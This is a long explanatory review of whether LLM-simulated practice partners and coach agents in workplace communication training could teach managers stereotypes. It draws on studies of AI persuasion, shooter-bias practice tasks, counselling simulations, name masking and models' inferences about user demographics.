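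Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political risk, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

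In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the strong effects seen in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

This seriously challenges the idea that a simulated partner will change how trainees see a group. A persona that never argues for a stereotype is more like the covert chatbot than the open persuader. If covert arguments over eight weeks barely change people's views, a few sessions with Denise seem unlikely to do so.

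There are three reasons why they might. The covert chatbot could influence people only when the topic came up, which may not have happened often, whereas the whole practice session is about Denise's behaviour. Employers can also require managers to practise, so managers can't avoid the exposure as easily as chatbot users can. And the chatbot argued against what people already believed, while a stereotyped persona usually confirms a widespread belief. Allan and colleagues' results suggest that confirming a stereotype is easier than challenging it. None of these differences has been tested in a training tool, so they are reasons to doubt the comparison but not evidence of harm.

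### From an AI that judges to an AI that behaves

Denise, the simulated older worker, just fails to find the button. A simulated partner doesn't usually tell the trainee what older workers are like. The results with faces, dots and pictures would extend to her only if several other things were also true.

The trainee would need enough examples to learn from. In the faces experiment, people's own answers had hardly changed after the first 50 sets, and the financial manager experiment used 300 views of AI pictures. A trainee may meet only four or five simulated employees, but each persona may have more effect than one picture, because a ten-minute conversation is far more memorable than a picture shown for a second and a half. Flattening could also speed up the learning. Glickman and Sharot argue that people learn quickly from AI because its judgements are more consistent than people's, and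 simulated older workers who all struggle with apps would be more consistent than real ones.

With so few partners, chance matters too. Suppose a trainee meets two older and two younger employees. If a stereotyped model portrays 80% of older employees and 40% of younger ones as struggling with the app, the trainee will see more older than younger employees struggle 65% of the time. But if a fair model portrays 60% of both groups as struggling, the trainee will still see that pattern 31% of the time by chance. So some trainees could pick up a stereotype that the model doesn't have, and others could miss one that it does.

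The trainee would also have to treat the persona's behaviour as evidence about real people. Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI had been trained to do the task, which gave them a reason to trust its answers. Trainees know that Denise is fictional, and may draw no more conclusions about real people from her than from a television character. But training companies sell their personas as realistic. A manager who believes this and blames Denise's trouble on her age has some reason to expect real older workers to have the same trouble.

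Any bias the trainee learned would then have to affect their conduct. The experiments mostly measured the same judgement, such as whether faces look sad, before and after contact with the AI. A manager who came to believe that "older workers struggle with apps" would have to act on that belief, for example by explaining something more slowly or leaving someone out of a project. That is a larger step than the experiments tested, although practice may make it smaller because trainees rehearse the conduct as well as the judgement behind it.

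Finally, the effect would have to last until the trainee meets a real employee. Glickman and Sharot did no delayed test and say further research is needed to find out how long the bias lasts. The nearest figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. However, that model was openly arguing for a political position, and its users didn't spend the month among people whose behaviour contradicted it, whereas a manager who works with capable older colleagues would regularly see the stereotype contradicted.

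## Do habits practised on simulated people carry over to real ones?

The fourth link in the chain is that a trainee's response to simulated partners becomes a habit, and the fifth is that the habit carries over to real people. The experiments in which people picked up a bias from an AI, such as Glickman and Sharot's with faces, measured people's judgements. Practice could also directly change how trainees behave, because they repeat a way of talking and see how the partner reacts.

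### How practice could teach a habit

Suppose a manager practises with ten older and ten younger simulated employees, all of whom have to start using a new scheduling app. Eight of the older ones and two of the younger ones are confused by it. The contingency measures how well age predicts confusion. It is the difference between two proportions:

P(confused | older) − P(confused | younger) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

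A contingency of 1 would mean that every older partner and no younger partner was confused. If five partners in each group were confused, the contingency would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and age would not predict confusion.

The manager can explain the app step by step or briefly. Suppose a step-by-step explanation works with confused partners but annoys the others, while a brief one does the opposite. The table shows how many of the twenty conversations would go well.

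| What the manager does | Eight older and two younger partners confused | Five of each confused |
|---|---|---|
| Explains step by step to everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Explains briefly to everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Explains step by step to older partners, briefly to younger ones | 16 | 10 |
| Asks what the partner knows, then chooses | 20 | 20 |

With the first set of partners, but not the second, a manager gets better results by using age as a guide than by treating everyone the same. A manager who only wants to do well in the exercise therefore has a reason to use age with the first set, and need not hold any opinion about older people or even notice the pattern.

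Asking first works best with either set, so the habit is most likely to form when the manager doesn't think to ask or has to choose an approach before the partner has said much.

The habit would help far less at work than it did with the simulated employees. If 55% of real older employees and 45% of younger ones were confused, going by age would suit 55% of all real employees, compared with 80% of the simulated ones. But the manager might not notice, since a colleague who gets an unnecessary explanation may just nod politely.

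### Practice with simulated suspects

The closest experiments on the fourth link come from research on police shootings. Participants play a police officer and decide whether to shoot each man who appears on a screen. The researchers control exactly how strongly race is associated with having a gun by setting how often men of each race are armed.

*Eliminating automatic racial bias* (Plant, Peruche and Butz, 2005) tested 125 students, none of them Black. Each picture showed a Black or White man's face with a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet, over part of it. Students had 630 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot", and a red message appeared for one second after each error. Half the pictures of each race included a gun, so race did not predict whether a picture included one. The instructions didn't mention race.

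In the first 80 pictures, students made more errors when a Black man was unarmed (3.95 out of about 20) than when he was armed (3.20). They made fewer errors when a White man was unarmed (3.38) than when he was armed (4.10). Both patterns fit the stereotype that Black men are dangerous. In the next 80 pictures, students made 2.58 errors with unarmed Black men and 2.93 with armed ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

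Two more experiments tested how long the improvement lasted and whether it depended on the contingency between race and guns in the practice pictures. In one, 123 students practised either the shooting task or a similar task in which they swatted insects and spared birds, and all did the shooting task a day later. In the other, 60 students practised with pictures in which 70% of the Black men and 30% of the White men had guns, a contingency of 0.4.

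The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants chose to shoot when they failed to tell a gun from a harmless object. A higher figure for Black men indicates racial bias.

| When participants were tested | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| First half of practice, race unrelated to guns | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Second half of the same practice | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A day after practice with race unrelated to guns | 0.47 | 0.44 |
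| A day after practice with insects and birds | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Second half of practice with Black men armed more often | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The bias disappeared when race didn't predict who was armed, and it was still absent a day later. When the pictures matched the stereotype, the bias remained but didn't grow. Plant and colleagues had thought it might not grow, because participants probably already expected Black men to be armed more often. Similarly, a stereotyped simulated partner might not make a manager's habits worse, but it could do harm by preserving a bias that practice with more varied partners would have reduced.

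The evidence for this is limited. The researchers tested the biased pictures in a separate, smaller experiment, so they didn't randomly assign people to biased or unbiased practice. They also advise caution because the result depends on finding no change. However, a 2013 study by Sim, Correll and Sadler also found that practice didn't reduce bias when it linked Black targets with danger.

In a fourth experiment on how the unbiased practice worked, students completed word fragments such as "R__E", which could become "race" or "rule". After the full practice, they produced an average of 1.3 race-related words out of a possible ten, compared with 2.0 after either a shorter version or no practice. Plant and colleagues conclude that participants had learned to disregard race because it didn't help them. Practising with varied simulated employees might similarly teach a manager to pay less attention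 to age, without improving the manager's opinion of older workers.

### What happens under pressure

In *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) tested whether practice still helps when people are distracted. They recruited 139 non-Black students and analysed results from the 122 who did both parts of the task properly. Of these, 54 had practised on 116 pictures and 68 on only 16.

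Everyone then did three rounds of 50 pictures while a recorded voice read out numbers. In one round, they could ignore the voice. In another, they had to say whether each number was above or below five, and in the hardest, whether it was higher or lower than the number before.

The researchers measured how readily participants chose to shoot men of each race. The table shows the difference between the two races, calculated from the published averages. Zero means no racial bias, and higher figures mean participants were more ready to shoot Black men.

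| Participants | Ignoring the numbers | Comparing with five | Comparing with the last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| More practice | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Practice nearly removed the bias when participants could concentrate, but when they had to think about the numbers, those who had practised were as biased as those who hadn't. Singh and colleagues conclude that practice had not removed the stereotype, and that participants had been making an effort to overcome it. They cite earlier findings that police officers showed no racial bias in their errors but were still faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men.

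The result isn't very strong. The rise in bias among the practised group was only just statistically significant. The two groups also ended up alike partly because bias fell among those with little practice. The researchers hadn't predicted that fall, and it may be due to chance.

If the conclusion is right, people may not keep up good habits from a quiet practice session during a busy week. A manager who has learned to ask before explaining could go back to making assumptions when three people are waiting outside the office. A habit that matches an existing stereotype might be easier to keep under pressure because it takes no effort, but the experiment didn't test this.

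Singh and colleagues also repeat an anecdote about a habit that did carry over from practice to real life. American police officers at firing ranges used to empty spent cartridge cases into their hands and pocket them, which reduced the cleaning afterwards. Some officers who died in gunfights had cases in their pockets because they had stopped to collect them mid-fight. The anecdote doesn't involve stereotypes, but it illustrates how people can carry over habits from practice that nobody meant to teach them.

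### Why conversation may differ

The shooting task leaves almost no time for thought. A manager talking to an employee usually has several seconds to choose their words, and can notice a patronising sentence before saying it or apologise afterwards. A manager in training may also have only a few practice conversations, whereas participants in the first shooting experiment made 160 decisions in one sitting.

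Other differences could make a bad habit easier to learn in conversation. Participants in the shooting task saw a red message whenever they were wrong, including when relying on race had caused the error. A manager who talks down to Denise may get no such feedback. If the model follows the manager's lead and plays her as confused, talking down to her seems justified. Some aspects of speech, such as tone of voice and interrupting, are also quick and unplanned, so they may be more like pressing a button than choosing words is.

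The shooting studies also tested people on the same computer task they had practised, so they provide evidence about how practice forms or weakens a habit, but not about whether the habit carries over to interactions with real people.

### What trainees learn from a partner's reactions

Studies of conversation practice with language models show more directly what trainees pick up. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain to practise with or without AI feedback. Each counsellor had text conversations with three patients played by GPT-4o, first in a ten-minute test, then in a 20-minute practice session, and finally in another ten-minute test. During the practice session, the feedback group could read AI feedback on each of their messages, with suggestions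 for a better reply.

The researchers used classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, to measure the share of each counsellor's messages that showed a particular skill. The table gives the change from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Share of messages with | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
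| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 |
| Good reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7* |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6* |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 |

Practice alone reduced counsellors' poor suggestions, but their empathy got worse. Louie and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the scheduling app example. Their prompts told the simulated patients to resist advice, so counsellors found that suggestions didn't work and made fewer of them. The patients didn't respond differently to empathetic messages, so counsellors had little reason to keep writing them.

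If this is right, people learn from a simulated partner's reactions, including ones its designers never thought about. A persona of an older person that becomes cheerful whenever someone explains things slowly would reward slow explanations, even if nobody intended that.

The drop in empathy may have another cause, however. All the counsellors met the patients in the same order, starting with a lonely man of 35 and ending with a young woman with low mood, who was less open about her feelings. The researchers say this may have led counsellors to ask more questions and show less empathy. Because both groups met the same patients, the 15-point difference in empathy between them is good evidence that feedback helped. The study gives weaker evidence that practice itself did harm, because it had no group that didn't practise.

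A larger study found no such harm. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 Americans comforted three simulated people with troubles such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. Each typed conversation lasted four minutes, and the order of the troubles was random. Among participants who got no feedback, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error could explain and 1.6% got worse. With an AI coach, 21.6% improved and 0.4% got worse. Practice alone may have looked harmless partly because the order was random, although the conversations were also much shorter than the counsellors' and the participants weren't training for a job.

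Both studies suggest that trainees learn more from a coach than from a simulated partner alone. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a few minutes of feedback changed how people wrote in their next conversation. They rarely copied the sentences the coach recommended, but 26% of conversations after AI coaching contained at least one three-word phrase from those sentences, such as "it sounds like". Some of this overlap would have happened without coaching, because such phrases are common.

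This makes stereotyped advice from a coach agent more worrying than a stereotyped partner, at least for the fourth link. But trainees don't accept everything a coach tells them. Some of the novice counsellors rejected feedback that contradicted what the patient had just said, or that seemed wrong for the case. A manager might likewise ignore advice to slow down for Denise if Denise had just described how she set up the app.

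Trainees may also misjudge what they have learned. In the study by Louie and colleagues, the group without feedback became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy declined.

### From the simulation to a real person

All the conversations in these two studies were with AI. A few other studies have tested trainees with people afterwards, as the fifth link requires.

*Rehearsal* (2023) describes a GPT-4 tool that plays the other side in an argument and shows how different replies would change its course. In the paper's experiment, 40 people watched a short video about conflict resolution and read a list of strategies. Half of them also practised with the tool. Each participant then had a typed argument with a researcher, who didn't know who had practised. Participants knew they were talking to a real person.

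| Average uses per conversation | Video and list only | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the interests behind the argument | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and other uses of power | 2.9 | 1.0 |

This is good evidence that a practised way of talking can carry over to a real person, at least for a short time. But the conditions were about as favourable to carry-over as possible. The test came straight after the practice and was also typed. The researcher followed a script, making concessions in response to cooperation and retaliating against threats, much as the simulated opponents did. A real colleague, by contrast, may stay angry however well a manager responds.

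People generally do best when the situation resembles the one they practised in, as Singh and colleagues note in their discussion of police training. Typed practice might therefore have less effect on meetings in person, as one of the CommCoach managers suspected, and any bad habits it teaches might also carry over less. Practice with a realistic voice is closer to a real meeting, so both good and bad habits may carry over more strongly.

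Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) describes another trial, with a longer period of practice and a spoken test. Half of the 30 autistic participants used a chatbot called Noora for four weeks. Noora made statements such as "I'm feeling really tired lately", asked the user for an empathetic reply and corrected poor ones. Users were asked to do ten of these exercises a day, five days a week. Before and after the four weeks, all the participants had a Zoom call with a member of the research team, who worked similar statements into the conversation. The Noora group's scores on the call rose by an average of 38%, while the other group's hardly changed.

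Medical students have shown less clear benefits. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, randomly assigned 50 students at a British medical school to their usual course or the same course plus a simulated patient. The researchers asked the second group to complete at least ten 20-minute sessions over three months. Examiners then scored all the students in a practical communication exam.

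Scores rose by about 11 points in the group with the simulated patient and 6 points in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 22, so the trial was too small to show whether the practice helped.

Wang and colleagues report that earlier trials had mixed results. In one with 56 students, those who practised with GPT-simulated patients scored 87 in an exam, compared with 74 for those who did ordinary role play. In another, with 378 students, AI patients and human actors both raised students' ratings of their own skills, but the actors raised them more.

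People may perform differently in an exam than on a ward or in an office. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of AI tools in dental education, found no study that had followed learners from AI practice to real patients. Most of the studies it covers assessed whether the tools were practical and whether learners liked them or felt more confident.

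These trials partly support the argument that bad habits could carry over because good ones do. In *Rehearsal* and the Noora trial, participants carried some good habits over to conversations with a real person. But they were trying to learn those habits, and the tools gave them goals and corrected them. A manager who picks up a different way of talking to older people would learn it by accident, from a pattern that nobody pointed out. The drop in poor suggestions among the novice counsellors suggests that people can learn from a partner's reactions without feedback, but that study didn't test the counsellors with a real client.

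### Meeting another group through a chatbot

Some researchers hope that talking to a simulated member of another group will make people less prejudiced towards real ones. Their work builds on research into intergroup contact, which has found that meeting members of another group, in person or online, can reduce prejudice against that group. A chatbot could offer some of the same experience to people who rarely meet members of the other group or feel anxious about doing so.

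*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that hostility between American Democrats and Republicans fell after they each had a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that represented the other party. The result suggests that people can apply what they learn from one simulated person to a whole group, which would also have to happen for biased habits to carry over from simulated people to real ones. However, people may find it easier to change their feelings about a party than about an ethnic group.

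If a pleasant chatbot can make people warmer towards a group, an incompetent or hostile one might make them colder. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites research in which people saw AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, which made them more open to opposing views. For the same reasons, people might be less wary of a stereotyped persona.

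People can also come to feel better about their opponents without understanding them more accurately. A conversation with a simulated opponent may go well mainly because the model is more polite than a person would be. Someone who then meets a less patient real opponent could be disappointed.

Hermann and colleagues propose designing agents that contradict the negative stereotype of their group. The shooting research suggests that this could create a new bias. Plant and colleagues argue that practising only with unarmed Black men and armed White men could bias people against White men, so they made race uninformative about who was armed. Counterbalancing applies the same idea to simulated partners by pairing each behaviour equally often with each group.

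*GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks for another group and is meant to prepare people to meet that group's members. The researchers expected it to improve attitudes, reduce anxiety and make people more willing to have direct contact. They cite a study in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator reduced anxiety and prejudice in discussions between ethnic groups. Participants in that study were talking to real people, however, so it doesn't show that a simulated person would have the same effect.

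Willingness to meet someone is closer to behaviour than a general feeling about a group is, but it doesn't measure how people behave when they meet. For example, a Republican who comes to feel warmer towards Democrats may still keep interrupting them.

None of these experiments varied how stereotyped a simulated partner was and then measured how people treated real members of that group. *Rehearsal* measured how people treated a real person, but it compared practice with no practice, and the other person's group was not a factor. The study of Democrats and Republicans was about groups, but it measured feelings rather than behaviour. The shooting experiments varied how closely race matched the stereotype, but participants responded only to photographs.

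## Does hiding names from the model remove the bias?

One way to stop a model from stereotyping an employee is to hide which groups the employee belongs to. CommCoach tried this by masking names, replacing them with a placeholder before text reaches the model. Masking could weaken the second link of the chain, in which the model plays a trait stereotypically, and could also make a coach agent's advice fairer. But a name is only one of many cues to group membership, and even without any cues the model still has to portray a particular person.

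### How the masking works

Wilhelm and colleagues describe CommCoach's method in an appendix:

1. A manager tells the coach agent about a situation at work, and the coach agent writes a scenario. Its instructions are to put a placeholder wherever the manager named the employee, and to use the name Taylor if the manager gave none.
2. The coach agent returns the employee's name separately from the scenario, which gives the software a name to look for.
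3. Before sending text to either agent, the software searches it for the names of the manager and the employee and swaps them for placeholders. It does this by pattern matching, an ordinary text search that doesn't need a language model.

If two managers send the same message, one to Sharla and one to Bob, in otherwise identical scenarios, the model receives the same text after masking, so the name can't affect its reply. CommCoach also ran both agents at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word each time, so the two replies should be almost the same. Telling a model not to stereotype doesn't guarantee that the name has no effect, and it hardly changed GPT-3.5's exam answers.

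However, the guarantee doesn't cover the first step. The instruction to replace the employee's name makes sense only if the coach agent has that name when it writes the scenario, so it could write different scenarios for Sharla and Bob before the name is masked.

Pattern matching also finds only the names it is set up to find. CommCoach masked the names of the manager and the employee, so a third colleague's name would reach the model, and a nickname or misspelling probably would too. A developer could instead ask a language model to find all the names, but models miss some. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names in sentences where the context made them ambiguous. The models found 20% to 40% fewer of these than of more recognisable names. A tool that relied on such a model would protect some employees better than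 others.

Masking also doesn't address the third link, the trainee's response to the label. The default scenario in CommCoach's editor calls the employee Taylor, but a manager who types "Sharla" instead knows the name. An expectation that Sharla will be emotional can still shape the manager's messages, and the model's replies can follow the manager's lead.

Wilhelm and colleagues do not report testing whether masking reduced bias in CommCoach. They present masking as a precaution and expect bias to become harder to control if users can set demographic traits.

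### What is left after masking

Suppose a manager wants to practise a conversation with Maria and writes, "Maria has missed two deadlines since she returned from maternity leave." The table shows what the model would read if the software removed more and more of the cues, with PARTNER as the placeholder.

| Removed | What the model reads | What it can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | PARTNER has missed two deadlines since she returned from maternity leave. | A woman who has recently had a baby, so probably not over 50 |
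| Name and pronoun | PARTNER has missed two deadlines since they returned from maternity leave. | The same |
| Name, pronoun and type of leave | PARTNER has missed two deadlines since they returned from leave. | Almost nothing about gender or age |

Masking the name does not hide Maria's gender, because the sentence contains two other cues to it. Masking may work better for ethnicity, because the name is the only part of the sentence that could suggest a Hispanic background.

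Only the last version hides her gender, but it also removes the reason the manager wanted to practise. Criticising someone who has just come back from maternity leave takes particular care, and a conversation about unspecified leave is poor preparation for it. Removing Morgan's daycare run would have the same effect. The software can't remove a cue that is part of the situation being practised without changing the exercise.

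Masking can even make a stereotype more likely, because a name can also be evidence that someone doesn't fit it. Suppose a scenario says that Bob keeps leaving early to collect a child from daycare, and contains no pronouns. The model would probably play a father, but if the name is masked, it can infer the parent's gender only from the daycare pickup. If, to use an invented figure, three quarters of the parents who leave early for daycare in its training text are mothers, a model that always picks the most likely option could play a mother every time.

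Some developers of masking methods deliberately leave pronouns in. *What is in a name?* (2025) describes a way to reduce name bias in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of a text. A language model first deletes the names but is instructed not to remove "he" or "she". This keeps sentences readable, but the text can still reveal a person's gender.

### How much bias comes from names?

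Models have associations with names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models' choices depended most on the gender a name suggested, then on the age it suggested, its popularity and its association with race. The preferences also varied a great deal with the sentence. But choosing a name for a blank is very different from playing an employee, so the study doesn't show how much masking names would improve a simulated partner.

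Names matter surprisingly little in studies that compare them with other cues. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models 1,666 questions, including whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was in the wrong in a dispute. Each question came with a cue to the user's age, gender or race. Eight kinds of task and three traits gave 24 comparisons for each type of cue.

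Answers differed significantly between groups in only one of the 24 comparisons when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but in 20 of the 24 when users stated their group outright. The one difference with names could easily be chance, because 24 independent tests at the 1% significance level the researchers used would produce at least one false positive about a fifth of the time.

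The third result matters most for masking. In another set of runs, the cue was a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot, which didn't explicitly mention the person's group. Answers then differed in nine comparisons. Something in those conversations affected the answers more than a name did, and masking names would not remove it. It may not have been the person's group, however, because the researchers used only five conversations for each group and didn't control their topics. Some of the differences may come from what those few people happened to discuss.

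All of this concerns the user's apparent identity, rather than the identity of a character the model plays, so it is most relevant to a coach agent, which reads the manager's messages and gives advice. A name may affect a model's output more when the model is instructed to act as the person with that name.

### Hobbies, habits and dialect

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied what a model infers about a user from everyday details. They wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. In some conversations, all the details fitted a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. In others, the user mentioned neutral things such as bread and water.

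The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. For each one, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model to predict which group the model has assigned to the user. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian details, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

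The models rarely stated these inferences when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" But when a user with stereotypically Asian tastes asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. As with GPT-3.5's bias about disabled people, asking the model directly doesn't reveal the bias.

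Users couldn't always correct the model by stating their gender, either. When users gave their gender at the start and then mentioned hobbies and habits stereotypical of another gender, Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by changing their internal numbers. This worked well when they pushed a model towards the group the user had stated. It mostly failed when they pushed it towards "no information", and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Name masking also aims to leave the model with no information about the person's group, but it is a much weaker method.

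Real trainees would give fewer clues than these invented users, who mentioned one stereotyped detail after another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) included real conversations in a similar comparison and asked models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

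| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's race stated | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | About 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Tonneau and colleagues didn't use a probe, and the earlier study found that a probe can detect what models don't reveal in their answers. The figures for earlier conversations may therefore be less reassuring than they look next to Gemma's 98.8%.

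OLMo's results suggest that a model may treat members of a group differently without inferring that they belong to it. OLMo never identified a user writing in the dialect as Black, yet its recommendations changed by 4% to 8% when the same question was in dialect instead of standard English. These were the largest dialect gaps of the three models. OLMo may have been reacting to informal wording rather than to anything it associates with race, but the effect on the advice would be the same for a Black manager who writes this way to a coach agent.

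Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a system can't discriminate on a trait it doesn't know about. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites an argument that general-purpose language models can't meet this standard, partly because they can infer people's groups from what they write. It suggests removing explicit references to a group from the input, or rewriting the input in standard dialect, but says these methods need more research. Rewriting would be awkward in a communication course, since the coach agent would be commenting on sentences the manager never wrote.

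### Leaving out race as well

A developer can go further than CommCoach and leave a trait out of the personas altogether. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of whether chatbots respond safely to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays the people seeking help, using 100 personas that the researchers developed with clinicians. Each persona has an age, a gender and a level of financial stress, along with clinical details such as suicide risk and social isolation. The researchers assign no race and keep the names out of the system prompt. They explain that the model might otherwise play stereotypes, especially of people who belong to several minority groups.

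They also assigned most characteristics at random within each level of suicide risk, so a persona's gender shouldn't predict whether it is isolated or reluctant to talk about suicidal thoughts, except by chance. This addresses how often each behaviour occurs in each group, which masking can't do. But GPT-5.2 wrote parts of the personas' life stories, which could have reintroduced stereotypes, although clinicians checked the final list.

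Belli and colleagues don't report a comparison with personas that include names and races, so their study can't show whether leaving these out helped. They acknowledge that the simulated users may still reinforce harmful stereotypes. Leaving out race also means the test can't show whether a chatbot responds worse to Black people in crisis. A training tool with the same omission would never prepare managers for a conversation in which race matters.

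### Who does the model play when nobody says?

If masking did remove every cue, the model would have to fall back on its own assumptions, or default persona. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, looked for default personas in five small models from 2024. They had GPT-4o write 100 scenarios about two people with unisex names, Alex and Blake, and checked them by hand. In one, Blake is a cautious supervisor and Alex wants to present a project to senior management. Each model played Blake, first with no demographic information and then with labels such as "middle-aged" or "Hispanic" for both people.

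The researchers turned each reply into a text embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. They then calculated the cosine distance between the reply with labels, **a**, and the reply without them, **b**:

C = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

C is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, meaning the replies are as similar as this method can measure, and it grows as the replies' meanings diverge. The reasoning is that if adding "middle-aged" hardly changes what Blake says, the model was already playing someone middle-aged.

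| Trait | Label for Blake that changed the reply least | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Able-bodied | 5 of 5 |
| Age | Middle-aged | 4 of 5 |
| Nationality | Native-born | 4 of 5 |
| Religion | Atheist | 4 of 5 |
| Race | Caucasian | 3 of 5 |
| Gender | Male or female | 2 of 5 each |

Tan and Lee describe the default as male, but that fits Alex, the person Blake is talking to, better than Blake. The label "atheist" probably has little effect because people seldom bring up religion when discussing a project, so it gives Blake nothing new to say. That is more likely than the models treating Blake as a committed atheist by default. "Able-bodied" and "Caucasian" may have little effect for the same reason, which would change how to read the whole table. Even so, if a model's unlabelled characters talk just like its White, able-bodied ones, trainees will get little practice with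 anyone else.

The labels that changed replies more sometimes made them worse. When Gemma 2 played an old Blake talking to a young Alex, it added "honey" and "kid", which it hadn't used without the labels. Leaving out the age would have avoided this, so masking a trait can prevent a caricature, even if the model then defaults to a middle-aged character.

When Tonneau and colleagues gave models no cue to the user's race, Llama and OLMo guessed White almost every time, while the newer GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". That is an improvement, but a model that has to play an employee with a home life and a way of talking can't leave the employee's race unknown.

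A gender-neutral name can still suggest a race. CommCoach's "Taylor" doesn't reveal a gender, but *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses Taylor, along with Riley and Quinn, as a gender-neutral name for White people. CommCoach's masking should hide the name from the employee agent, but the trainee still sees it and may picture a White colleague.

Models also fill in personality traits that a persona leaves unspecified. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas with some traits specified and examined the rest. When a specified trait had a stereotype, the models tended to follow it. For example, they played economists as more introverted than people in other jobs, and sad people as less conscientious than happy ones. Otherwise, the personas were mostly cheerful, agreeable and conscientious.

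A simulated employee whose name is hidden, and who has no description beyond the scenario, would probably resemble this pleasant default. If a manager then adds "defensive" or "withdrawn", the model may infer a demographic group from that word, as GPT-4o and Claude did from personality scores. Masking names would not prevent this, because the model would be inferring the group from the description.

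## Should users be able to set demographic traits, and what are the alternatives?

Masking hides a trait from the model, but a developer can also act at the first link of the chain by deciding who may set the trait. Wilhelm and colleagues advise designers to watch for biases in users as well as in the system, but they don't say whether managers should get the age and education settings that one manager requested.

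### The argument over restriction

Stated demographic labels change models' answers far more often than names do, so a model has less to build a caricature from if users can't enter a label such as "58-year-old woman".

In apps with few restrictions, testers easily provoked harmful racial stereotypes from AI companions, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*. The testers were trying to provoke harmful responses, so their results don't show what users usually get. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2025) found that how safely a character behaved was correlated with its gender, age, appearance and occupation. These correlations don't show that the labels themselves caused the differences, since people who write characters may give some groups nastier personalities. The study suggests milder measures than a ban, such as warning users when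 they select a character likely to be unsafe, or helping them design their own characters.

Restricting demographic settings could also stop people from picking a group to rehearse conflict with. A manager who makes every difficult employee a young Black man practises confrontation only with young Black men. A fairer model wouldn't prevent this, because the manager created the pattern.

But without the setting, managers can still type demographic cues, and the model can still fill in a group itself, as happened with gender in CommCoach's scenarios. A setting at least leaves a record, so a company could count how often its managers make the difficult employee young, Black or male, which is harder to do when the cues are scattered through free text.

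The main argument against restricting demographic settings is that trainees need practice with varied people, and models may leave out young and old people unless users ask for them. Leaving groups out also treats the model's default person as the normal one.

Some people are hard to reach except through simulation. In *Persona-L has Entered the Chat*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024) had six people who design or manage digital products try a tool that simulates people with Down syndrome, then interviewed them. One thought the tool could bring in groups that product teams usually disregard, because she could get some input from it instead of saying she had no time to make her product more inclusive.

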